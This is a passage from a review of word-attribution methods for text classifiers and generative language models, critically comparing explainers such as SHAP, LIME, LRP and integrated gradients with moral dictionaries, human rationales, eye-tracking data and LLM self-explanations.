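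Such cancellation can't happen with absolute scores. Agiollo and colleagues report no positive correlation under any of the pooling rules they show, so cancellation is unlikely to explain all their results. Even with absolute scores, a model can still link a word to the wrong label. The LSTM in Constantinescu and colleagues' study always predicted degradation for "traitor", even when annotators had chosen betrayal. A faithful explanation of that model would give "traitor" a high score for degradation, which would lower the correlation with a dictionary that lists it under betrayal. This problem may be smaller for the BERT model that Agiollo and colleagues explained, because Constantinescu and colleagues found that BERT could link the same word to different labels.

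### Asking people about SHAP's word lists

Liscio and colleagues also asked people to judge their SHAP word lists, but the question was how similar the lists were, not whether the words suited the label. They first calculated the distance between the lists for the same label in two collections:

distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)/n

Here a and b are a word's z-scores in the two collections, and n is the number of words that occur in both.

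People then saw the ten highest-scoring words for the same label in three collections, with larger bubbles for higher scores, and rated on a six-point scale whether the first collection was more similar to the second or the third. The seven collections and ten labels gave 1,050 such comparisons. Three people judged each one, and 159 people took part. Their answers were fairly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.66 (1 would mean perfect agreement).

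The average Spearman correlation between people's answers and the calculated distances was 0.4, but it varied greatly between labels:

| Label | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.74 |
| Betrayal | 0.63 |
| Harm | 0.57 |
| Loyalty | 0.52 |
| Subversion | 0.51 |
| Degradation | 0.35 |
| Care | 0.34 |
| Cheating | 0.23 |
| Authority | 0.20 |
| Purity | −0.05 |

The correlations for individual collections ranged from 0.31 for the Baltimore and Hurricane Sandy tweets to 0.50 for hate speech. The number of tweets with a label had a correlation of only 0.24 with the agreement, so it explains little of the difference between labels.

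The study tests whether the distance formula matches people's impression of how similar the lists are, so the 0.4 is not evidence that people and SHAP agree about moral words. Participants never saw the tweets, only words that SHAP had already chosen. Their judgments therefore provide little evidence about whether the lists are correct. If SHAP had listed "table", "green" and "Tuesday" under fairness for two collections, people would still have judged the lists similar, and the formula would have given a small distance.

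When two collections had similar word lists, a model for one usually did better on the other. The correlation between F1 and the distance between lists was −0.79 overall, but it was positive for Baltimore (0.43) and hate speech (0.31). This suggests that the lists contain some information about the models, but part of the correlation may come from the distance formula, which divides by n outside the square root. With the same typical difference between z-scores, two collections that share 4,000 words have half the distance of two that share 1,000. A model would probably also do better on tweets with a familiar vocabulary, so sharing more words could both lower the distance and raise F1. Repeating the calculation with the SHAP scores shuffled among the words would show how much of the correlation depends on the scores.

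### Experiments that could find the cause

A researcher could start by training a linear classifier on the Baltimore tweets and correlating its weights with each dictionary. Such a classifier gives each lemma a fixed weight for each label, so no explainer is needed. A correlation near zero would suggest that the dictionaries don't describe the words that are useful for labelling these tweets. Agiollo and colleagues would then have little reason to expect explanations of BERT to match the dictionaries. A clearly positive correlation would rule out this reason for a mismatch, although BERT could still rely on other words.

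The same classifier could also test the pooling. Leave-one-out, gradient × input and SHAP should all give each word in the input a score close to its weight, apart from a constant that depends on the method's baseline. If an explainer's pooled scores didn't correlate with the known weights, the problem would be in the method or the pooling, not the dictionary.

A researcher could test the explainers on BERT itself by relabeling the training data with a rule, for example that a tweet belongs to fairness if and only if it contains a fairness word from the dictionary. If the new model followed the rule on unseen tweets, it would have to use the dictionary words, and a good explainer should show this. The approach resembles a planted shortcut, but with a whole dictionary instead of one or two made-up tokens.

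Masking would show whether the original model uses the dictionary words. A researcher could replace them with a mask token, measure how much the predictions change, and compare this with the effect of masking other words that occur equally often. The two experiments on BERT should have different results depending on why the original correlation was zero:

| Main cause | Correlation for BERT trained on the dictionary rule | Effect of masking dictionary words in the original model |
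|---|---|---|
| The explainers miss the words BERT uses | Near zero | Large |
| BERT relies on event-specific words | Positive | Small |
| BERT relies on moral words missing from the dictionary | Positive | Small |
| The role of a word depends on its context | Positive | Large, but in different directions |

Event-specific words and moral words missing from the dictionary lead to the same results, so telling them apart would require people's judgements. Researchers could show participants an explainer's top words for a label and ask which ones express the concept, first without any tweets and then with some of the tweets that contain them. Participants would probably accept a missing moral word without seeing the tweets, but accept a word like "riots" only after seeing how the tweets use it.

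The masking test would take relatively little work, because Liscio and colleagues have published their code and all seven trained models. Agiollo and colleagues explained different models, so a researcher would also need to repeat the dictionary comparison on the published ones.

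## Comparisons with words people mark or look at

Researchers can also ask people to read a classifier's input and mark the words that justify its label, which are called a human rationale. Unlike a dictionary entry, a rationale depends on the sentence. For example, a reader can mark "cold" as a reason for a negative label in a review of soup and for a positive label in a review of beer. Eye-tracking records which words people look at while they read, which is less deliberate than marking them.

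### How researchers collect and score rationales

The instructions given to annotators influence which words they mark. In e-SNLI, according to DeYoung and colleagues, annotators had to mark words in both sentences of a contradictory pair, but could only mark words in the second sentence of a neutral pair. If a model recognises neutral pairs by comparing the two sentences, a faithful explainer will also give high scores to words in the first, and these will all count as errors.

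Annotators may also stop once they have marked enough words to justify the label. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish these sufficient rationales from comprehensive ones, which contain all the evidence. If a rationale is only sufficient, an explanation method scores lower when it highlights other valid evidence in the text.

Suppose a person marks "best" and "unpredictable" in "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". An explainer ranks "best" first, "comedy" second and "unpredictable" third, and the researcher counts these three words as the explainer's selection:

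| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2 shared words/3 selected words | 0.67 |
| Recall | 2 shared words/2 marked words | 1.00 |
| Token F1 | 2 × 0.67 × 1/(0.67 + 1) | 0.80 |
| Jaccard overlap | 2 shared words/3 words in either set | 0.67 |
| Average precision | (1/1 + 2/3)/2 | 0.83 |

Token F1 and Jaccard overlap (J) always rank explainers in the same order on a single text, because F1 = 2J/(1 + J). Average precision doesn't need a cut-off. It goes down the explainer's ranking, records the precision at each word the person marked, and averages the results. This approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). In a long text, a random ranking has an AUPRC close to the share of words that people marked, so values from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

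DeYoung and colleagues also use IOU F1, which gives credit for partial matches. A selected phrase counts as correct if its Jaccard overlap with a marked phrase is more than 0.5. For the marked phrase "most unpredictable comedy", selecting "unpredictable comedy" is correct (an overlap of 2/3), but selecting only "comedy" is not (1/3).

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that F1 measures don't account for degrees of importance or for words with the same meaning. If a person marks only "dull" in a review and the explainer selects only "boring", the overlap is zero.

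### How far annotators agree

An explainer can hardly be expected to match a rationale perfectly if people don't match each other. Simple percentages exaggerate their agreement, because most words in a text remain unmarked. Suppose two people each mark 4 words in a text of 20, and 2 of the words are the same. They agree on 16 of the 20 words, or 80%, but would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

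κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.38

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and works for any number of annotators. DeYoung and colleagues report kappa for six datasets, and Muscato and colleagues report alpha for two collections of social media posts:

| Dataset | Task | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Checking claims | κ = 0.85 |
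| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | κ = 0.74 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | κ = 0.73 |
| Film reviews | Sentiment | κ = 0.71 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | κ = 0.62 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | κ = 0.62 |
| HateBRXplain | Offensive comments in Portuguese | α = 0.62 |
| HateXplain | Hate speech in English | α = 0.49 |

Some of the kappa values are probably too high. For e-SNLI, BoolQ and the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority, which included that annotator's own vote. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives an alpha of 0.84 for the short film reviews in SST-2, but its two annotators checked words that a language model had suggested. Seeing the same suggestions may have made their answers more alike.

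These figures help interpret an explainer's score, but they aren't a strict upper limit. A majority vote removes some individual variation, so an explainer could match the majority better than a typical annotator does.

### Words that suggest gender stereotypes

Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, compared the output of four explainers with words that people marked. They fine-tuned BERT on 789 short statements to recognise gender stereotypes, and it reached an F1 of 0.71 on the other 2,029. Three crowd workers then marked the words that suggested a stereotype in each statement BERT had correctly classified as stereotypical.

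After removing careless answers, the researchers had 1,371 texts left. At least two annotators agreed on a word in 1,328 of these (97%), but all three agreed in only 540 (39%). Four words, "woman", "men", "man" and "male", made up 84% of the unanimous choices.

Jeyaraj and Delany repeated the experiment with hate speech and film reviews. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap with words that at least two annotators chose, except in the column for unanimous choices:

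| Explainer | Stereotypes | Stereotypes, unanimous | Hate speech | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Attention | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

For the stereotypes, SHAP, attention and integrated gradients overlapped with each other by 93% to 96%. This is far higher than in other studies of BERT-like models, and the way Jeyaraj and Delany selected words may explain it. They ignored stop words and chose the score threshold for each explainer that gave the best overlap with people's words. If the thresholds were low enough to include almost every remaining word, the three explainers would agree even if their scores were very different.

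Such a selection could also produce the overlap with people. If a text has eight words apart from stop words and people mark three, selecting all eight gives an overlap of 3/8 = 0.38. Jeyaraj and Delany don't report the result of selecting every word, so their figures don't show that the explainers' scores helped to find the words people marked. They report that people usually chose fewer words than any of the four explainers, and that LIME chose the fewest of the four.

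The researchers say LIME selects different words because its explanations are local, and they describe SHAP and integrated gradients as global. But all four methods score the words for a single prediction, so all four are local. The researchers also find it interesting that explainers rarely pick pronouns such as "he" and "her". Standard lists of stop words include these pronouns, so the researchers may have excluded them in advance.

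Jeyaraj and Delany tried several combinations of explainers. The best had an overlap of 38.2% with people's words, compared with 37.9% for attention alone. Because this is the best of several results, the gain of 0.3 percentage points is too small to show that combining explainers helps.

The low overlap for film reviews may be due more to the reviews' length than to the explainers. If an explainer selects 100 words and people agree on five, the overlap can't exceed 0.05. People also found the task difficult. In 89% of the positive reviews, no two annotators agreed on any word.

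### Six explainers on five models

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) tests whether agreement with people depends on model size. The five models range from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to DeBERTa-xlarge. Three machine learning experts ranked the important words in 100 IMDb film reviews and 100 tweets. The table gives the mean average precision for three of the models. Grad-CAM is a gradient method originally developed for images.

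| Explainer | Reviews, TinyBERT | Reviews, BERT-base | Reviews, DeBERTa | Tweets, TinyBERT | Tweets, BERT-base | Tweets, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
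| Attention | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

LIME matched the experts best in every case except BERT-base on tweets, where LRP and SHAP did better. LIME's agreement with people fell from TinyBERT to BERT-base on both datasets before rising again, although Mersha and colleagues conclude that it increases with model size.

From TinyBERT to DeBERTa, agreement with the experts' rankings rises for LIME and SHAP but falls for LRP and attention. The experts' rankings were the same throughout, so they can't explain the opposite trends. A change in the words the models use should move agreement in the same direction for every faithful explainer, so at least some of the differences must come from the explainers themselves.

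A score of 0.97 is surprisingly high given how often people disagree with each other, and its meaning depends on what counts as a match. The formula counts a word if it "matches the corresponding word in the human annotation", which could mean that the word appears anywhere in the experts' list or that it has the same rank. Suppose the experts rank "best", "unpredictable" and "comedy" in that order, and an explainer swaps the first two. Average precision is 1 if position doesn't matter and 0.11 if it does.

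Studies also differ on which explanation method agrees most with people. LIME and Partition SHAP did best in Kamp and colleagues' study of e-SNLI, while gradient methods did best in Atanasova and colleagues' comparison. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) tested seven methods and found that integrated gradients did best and some others were not significantly better than random scores.

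### Forty-two readers and a hundred copies of one model

Most comparisons use one trained model and combine the annotators' choices into one rationale. Sen and colleagues (2020), for example, compared models' attention with "human attention maps" showing the words people highlighted. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, object that such comparisons overlook variation among both people and models.

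In one study, 26 journalism students and 16 other people classified the openings of French-language newspaper articles as news or opinion, then highlighted their reasons in three colours according to importance. The study also trained 100 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model, on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the random seed, and used LRP to explain each copy's predictions. LRP has no random steps, so any variation between explanations came from training.

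The analysis covers ten texts, five of each kind. Bogaert and colleagues chose them at random from 16 texts that all the students had classified the same way, so people probably agreed more about these than they would about typical texts.

Bogaert and colleagues measured how similar the explanations were by correlating each one with the average of the others from the same group, then averaging the results. People agreed with each other more than the models did on the single most important word, but less when every word was compared. With every word included, the models' average correlations were about 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. People were slightly more consistent about opinion than about news.

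Averages contain less noise than individual explanations, so these values are higher than the correlation between two individual models. If every pair of explanations has a correlation of ρ, the correlation of one explanation with the average of m others is

ρ√m/√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 99 other models, values of 0.4 to 0.5 correspond to a ρ of only about 0.17 to 0.26. Two copies of CamemBERT that give the same answer can therefore have quite different LRP explanations for an opinion text. If a study trains only one copy, its results don't show whether its explainer would match people equally well on another.

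People highlighted fewer words than LRP, often in longer phrases. In one opinion text, they mostly chose judgemental verbs such as "mock" and "retaliate", while LRP gave the highest scores to connectives such as "when", "however" and "because". In a news text, people chose sources, dates and figures, whereas LRP emphasised quotation marks and the verb "comments". All of these can indicate a text's genre, so the LRP explanations aren't necessarily wrong.

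Another text shows how much the explanation depends on the prediction. Every person labeled it opinion, but 57 of the 100 models classified it as news. The models that predicted news shared almost no top words with those that predicted opinion. For the models that predicted opinion, the word most consistently ranked first was "raison", from a French phrase meaning "to be right to". People also considered this word the most important.

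Bogaert and colleagues then converted the LRP scores to the same four levels as the human highlights, with the same number of words at each level. This made the two groups more similar in how consistent their explanations were, and made the heatmaps look more human. They warn that the resulting ties can raise correlations without any change in the model's reasoning. Apart from those ties, the conversion keeps LRP's order of words, so it can't correct a ranking that puts the wrong words first.

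### What eye movements add

Readers mark words after they have understood a text and chosen a label, but their eye movements show how they read it. As *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts* (2018) notes, readers often skip words, look at the same word again or go back to an earlier one. These movements can reveal words that a reader needed to understand the text but wouldn't give as a reason for the label.

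However, looking at a word for a long time doesn't necessarily mean that it affected the decision. Long and unfamiliar words generally take longer to read, so a reader may look at "unpredictable" for longer than "best" even if both contribute equally to a positive impression.

*TurkEyes* (2020) describes a similar difference for images. People's eyes tend to go spontaneously to faces and the centre of the picture, but when people mark a picture deliberately, they mark whole objects. Similarly, the long phrases that people highlighted in newspaper articles may include words they would barely look at.

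*A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking, Annotations* (2022) compares eye movements, words people marked and model-based scores for features of writing style. The three differed substantially. Of the eye-tracking measures, dwell time, the total time spent looking at a word, overlapped most with both the marked words and the model scores.

Some words stood out in both the eye-tracking data and the model scores but not in the annotations. The paper suggests that language models may share some automatic aspects of human reading that people don't report. A simpler explanation would be that word length and frequency affect both reading time and model scores. Comparing words of similar length and frequency would help distinguish the two explanations.

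### Do the highlights help readers?

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, measured whether highlights help people classify texts. One hundred employees of a consulting firm each labelled 100 film reviews or descriptions that a DistilBERT model had classified correctly. The highlights came from LIME, SHAP, last-layer attention or random scores. The table shows the average response time and accuracy:

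| Task | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 11.21 s, 95.2% |
| Horror or comedy | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 8.79 s, 79.9% |
| Action or drama | 10.85 s, 85.9% | 11.25 s, 84.9% | 11.66 s, 80.0% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

The largest benefit came from attention highlights in the action and drama task, where people were 1.4 seconds faster and 2.9 percentage points more accurate than with random highlights. In the same task, people were less accurate with SHAP's highlights than with random ones. For horror and comedy, random highlights worked about as well as the others.

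Readers may also misunderstand highlights. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), participants saw a word's importance score and rated how important the word had been to a model. Their ratings depended not only on the score but also on the length of the word and the sentence, and many participants mixed in their own opinion of the word's importance. A faithful explanation can therefore mislead readers even if every score is displayed correctly.

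### What a match with people proves

DeYoung and colleagues point out that agreement with a human rationale doesn't show that the model used those words. Take a negative film review that contains both "3 out of 10" and "dull". A person asked about the writing might mark only "dull", and a model might rely on either the rating or the word. Imagine two explainers, one perfectly faithful and one that always selects emotional words without looking at the model:

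| What the model relies on | Faithful explainer | Explainer that always picks emotional words |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | Matches the person | Matches the person |
| "3 out of 10" | Doesn't match | Matches the person |

The second explainer always scores at least as well as the faithful one, although it gives no information about the model. A developer who chose between them by agreement with people would not discover that the classifier depends on ratings.

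Some matches are still informative despite this example. LIME has no list of emotional words and uses only the classifier's responses to altered copies of a text. If it repeatedly ranks "dull" above other adjectives, removing "dull" probably does change the output. Matches from attention weights and gradients are weaker evidence, because these can reflect what a model learned about words before training on the task. Even LIME's match with people's choices should be better than the match from selecting all nouns, verbs and adjectives.

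A mismatch between an explanation and the words people marked may come from the model, the explanation method or the annotation. As with the dictionary words, masking the marked words would help show whether the model depends on them. A second group of annotators would show whether the marks are reliable.

Researchers also disagree about whether plausibility is a sensible goal. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) argue that pursuing it is an ethical problem, because an explainer optimised to convince people may give false reasons for a decision. Zhou and colleagues (2022) argue that if two explainers are equally correct, the one that agrees more with people may be preferable because it is easier to understand. These positions are compatible as long as researchers first check that an explainer is faithful.

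### Training classifiers on human rationales

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, change the classifier and leave the explainer alone. During training, the classifier sees the full text, the human rationale on its own and random selections of words from the same text. It minimises

total loss = w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × rationale loss, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

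The rationale loss falls when the rationale gives the correct class a higher output than the random words do. A larger w₂ therefore encourages the classifier to rely on the words people marked.

Resck and colleagues trained models with different weights and chose one with a good balance between accuracy and AUPRC. The table compares the chosen models with ordinary training, using LIME as the explainer. The original AUPRC values were calculated from the published absolute and relative changes. TF-IDF is a simple classifier that uses weighted word counts.

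| Dataset | Model | Original AUPRC | Change in AUPRC (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | 81% | +1.11 | −0.80 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | 70% | +2.46 | −0.84 |
| HateXplain | TF-IDF | 65% | +6.96 | −9.35 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 11% | +0.50 | −0.28 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | 11% | +0.39 | +0.28 |
| Film reviews | TF-IDF | 12% | +0.85 | +0.56 |
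| Tweets | DistilBERT | 67% | +1.32 | +0.09 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | 63% | +0.64 | +0.37 |
| Tweets | TF-IDF | 63% | +0.40 | +0.24 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, except for TF-IDF on hate speech, but plausibility also rose only slightly for most models. Resck and colleagues selected the models by hand from results on the test data, which makes the trade-off look somewhat better than it would on new texts. For DistilBERT on hate speech, the average gain was 1.1 points across all explanations, but about half of them already had a perfect AUPRC. Among the rest, the average gain was 3.3 points.

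Sufficiency improved by 0.25 for the same model, while comprehensiveness fell by 0.03. Resck and colleagues treat this as evidence that the explanations remained faithful. But with the new training, the classifier learns to recognise a class from a few isolated words, which is what it must do in a sufficiency test. Sufficiency could therefore improve even if LIME's explanations were no more faithful than before.

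In reply to Jacovi and Goldberg, Resck and colleagues say they never train the explainer to convince anyone. This defence is reasonable for LIME, whose scores can only change if the classifier's outputs change. It is less convincing for methods that train attention weights to match human rationales and then present them as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues cite work by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showing that a model can easily learn misleading attention weights.

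Muscato and colleagues tested both kinds of training on hate speech. Supervised rational attention (SRA) trains the attention weights directly, while masked rationale prediction (MRP) first teaches the model to predict hidden parts of the rationale and then trains it to classify. They took explanations from attention in both cases:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Token F1 with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
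|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | MRP | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| HateXplain | SRA | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| HateBRXplain | MRP | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.04 |

SRA matched people better on both datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the Portuguese comments, both measures of faithfulness also improved. On the English posts, sufficiency improved but comprehensiveness fell, so faithfulness did not clearly improve.

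These models learned from majority votes, which discard a word if only one of three annotators marks it. Muscato and colleagues also trained models on soft rationales, which give such a word a partial score. With one version of SRA, this raised AUPRC from 0.75 to 0.80 on the English posts but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.81 on the Portuguese comments. Their conclusion that softer rationales do better on evaluation measures therefore doesn't always hold for agreement with people. They used a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

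## What carries over to models that generate text

A classifier produces one output for each text, so two explainers can both explain the same number. A model that writes an answer computes new probabilities for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers must therefore choose which part of the answer to explain and which words to score. If they choose differently, their scores can disagree even when they use the same explainer on the same answer.

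### One translation, two sets of scores

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". When the model chooses "noir", its input is the prompt and the words it has already written, "Le chien est", which Nguyen calls the generated prefix. A researcher can score the prompt and the prefix together, or keep the prefix in place and score only the prompt.

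An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose "black" raises the logit of "noir" by 3, and any sign that the answer should be in French raises it by 8. Either the word "French" in the prompt or the prefix is a sufficient sign. If the prefix counts as one item, the Shapley values are:

| Part of the input | Prompt and prefix scored | Only the prompt scored |
|---|---|---|
| "black" | 3 | 3 |
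| "French" | 4 | 0 |
| "Le chien est" | 4 | not scored |
| Total | 11 | 3 |

"French" ranks above "black" in one column and below it in the other, but both columns are correct. "French" shares the 8 points with the prefix when the prefix can also be absent, and adds nothing when the prefix always stays in place.

The score of 0 doesn't mean that the instruction had no influence on the translation, since without it the model might never have written "Le chien est". To include this influence, a researcher can explain the whole answer through its log-probability:

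log p(answer) = log p(Le | prompt) + log p(chien | prompt, Le) + …

The first term has no prefix, so "French" can get a high score there.

Nguyen calls the opposite mistake the self-attribution fallacy. A developer who wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact scores the entire input and finds that the preceding words of the summary score highest. The developer concludes that the source document played no part, but the scores show only which words helped to predict the next one.

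### The same explainer under different settings

To avoid such confusion, Nguyen proposes that researchers state an "attribution contract" with five parts: the quantity they explain, what they hold fixed, which output they explain, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score.

Nguyen tested these choices with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. When the whole input could receive scores, the generated prefix got 29% of the total absolute score, the question got 25%, and the system prompt, which contains general instructions, got 10%. The remaining 36% went to chat-formatting markers, which carry no content.

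Changing one setting at a time also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens:

| Settings compared | Spearman correlation | Top-5 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix scored or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

As the last row shows, integrated gradients can rank words differently for the probability and the log-probability, even though the two always rise together. At any single input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so both gradients rank the words identically. Integrated gradients, however, average over a path from the baseline to the input, and the probability changes along that path. Points where it is high therefore count for more when the researcher explains the probability than when they explain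 the log-probability.

A correlation of about 0.5 between two different explainers could thus come entirely from their settings. This matters in practice because software packages use different settings. Nguyen reports that Inseq and Captum typically explain the next token and include the prefix in what they score, while ContextCite explains the whole answer and scores only the context supplied to the model. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, since Nguyen's measurements cover one explainer, mainly one model, and short answers.

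### How explainers work on a written answer, and what they cost

Perturbation methods need few changes if the researcher keeps the original answer fixed. The researcher removes a word from the prompt, places the original answer after the shortened prompt, and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. The model can score all the answer's tokens in one forward pass because it doesn't have to generate them again. LIME and SHAP can use this log-probability as they would a classifier's output.

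Letting the model write a new answer to each shortened prompt is a different experiment, and it requires a measure of how similar two answers are. It may be the only option with commercial models that return only text. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) claims that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text. This objection is fair when only the text is available, but the Shapley formula applies unchanged to a fixed answer with known probabilities. In that case, v(S) is the log-probability of the answer when only the prompt words in S are present.

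If a model chooses its words partly at random, it can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers must also decide which answer to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) runs each prompt 500 times and takes the most frequent answer. This makes sense for short answers, but 500 long answers may all be different, in which case none is the most frequent.

Gradient methods differentiate the logit or log-probability of a chosen token with respect to the embeddings of the tokens before it. For a whole answer, they can differentiate the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities or produce a separate set of scores for each answer token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that noise can accumulate over the steps of generation.

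The number of runs depends on the method and on what it explains. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 16, it would be:

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, whole answer | 1,001 |
| LIME with 5,000 masked copies, whole answer | 5,000 |
| Gradient × input, whole answer | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps, whole answer | 50 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps, each answer token separately | 800 |

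A gradient run takes more compute than an ordinary run because it includes a backward pass, and it requires access to the model's internals. Sarpong and Commey consider integrated gradients too computationally demanding to use on a model with a trillion parameters.

Some large models also break an assumption behind integrated gradients. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly as the input moves along the path, and the gradient doesn't capture the resulting jumps in output. In Nguyen's test on 60 of the questions, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change, even with 200 steps. Keeping the original choice of sub-networks throughout the path reduced the gap to 17%.

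Removing tokens in the order of these incomplete scores still worked better than removing them in random order for 91% of the answer tokens tested. Beating random order is a low standard, but it shows that an explainer can fail to meet its mathematical guarantee and still rank tokens better than chance.

### Why the model chose the wrong token

Someone who debugs a model often wants to know why it wrote one word instead of another. Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two logits:

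Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of a better token

A positive score means that an input token pushed the model towards the wrong choice, and a negative score means it pushed towards the better one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this scoring to mistakes on four benchmarks that test instruction-following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks with software tools. It used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. AttnLRP needs one backward pass, whereas leave-one-out would need more than 12,000 runs for an average input in the tool-use benchmark.

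In one example, the prompt asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The small model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. Tan and colleagues report that the word "commas" in the prompt did not get the negative score it should have had in the small model, but did in a larger Qwen3 model.

The researchers sorted the mistakes by whether the scores revealed a cause. For three benchmarks, the scores of the input words alone revealed a cause in most cases, and the most common problem was too little weight on relevant words. Many mathematical mistakes remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced scores through the model's layers.

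These results apply only to selected mistakes. Tan and colleagues kept a case only if replacing the wrong token with the better one put the answer back on track, which left 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark. A mistake that develops gradually over several sentences has no such token. The sample size is also unclear. The main text implies about 196 usable cases, including about 145 from three benchmarks for which an appendix gives only 57.

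The researchers also judged by eye whether the scores explained a mistake. Two annotators agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their categories. Agreement later reached 88% on the programming benchmark. The share of "explained" mistakes therefore depends partly on what convinces a researcher, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

A masking test on 60 mistakes provides better evidence of faithfulness. The researchers masked each method's highest-ranked tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. The gradient may have done worse partly because its scores don't show whether a word favours the wrong token or the better one, and masking a word that favours the better one doesn't help. The test has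 no random ranking for comparison, and masking may replace one wrong token with another.

The choice of the better token also affects the explanation. Tan and colleagues tried three alternatives in each of 12 cases, and on average, 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the wrong token stayed the same.

### Asking the model which words mattered

A model that writes text can also produce its own word scores when asked. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to classify film reviews and score every word from −1 to 1, either before or after giving the label. These self-explanations did about as well as LIME and leave-one-out in deletion tests, but differed greatly from both methods on the agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues.

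Rounded scores may explain some of this difference. For the review "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT gave two words 0.75, two words 0.5 and everything else 0, including the full stop. This ties 12 of the 36 pairs of tokens, so Kendall's tau without a correction for ties can't exceed 24/36 = 0.67. ChatGPT's stated confidence in the label causes a similar problem for leave-one-out. It was 1.0 for this review, and any word whose removal leaves it at 1.0 gets a score of 0.

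In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on entity resolution, or deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. They used ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets of products, restaurants, books and other items. One prompt asked only for an answer and an explanation, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third included ten worked examples.

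The models scored both whole fields, such as a camera's model name, and individual words. They also proposed counterfactuals, which are changes to the records that should reverse the answer. For instance, if the records are "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750", changing "D850" to "D750" should change the answer from "different" to "same".

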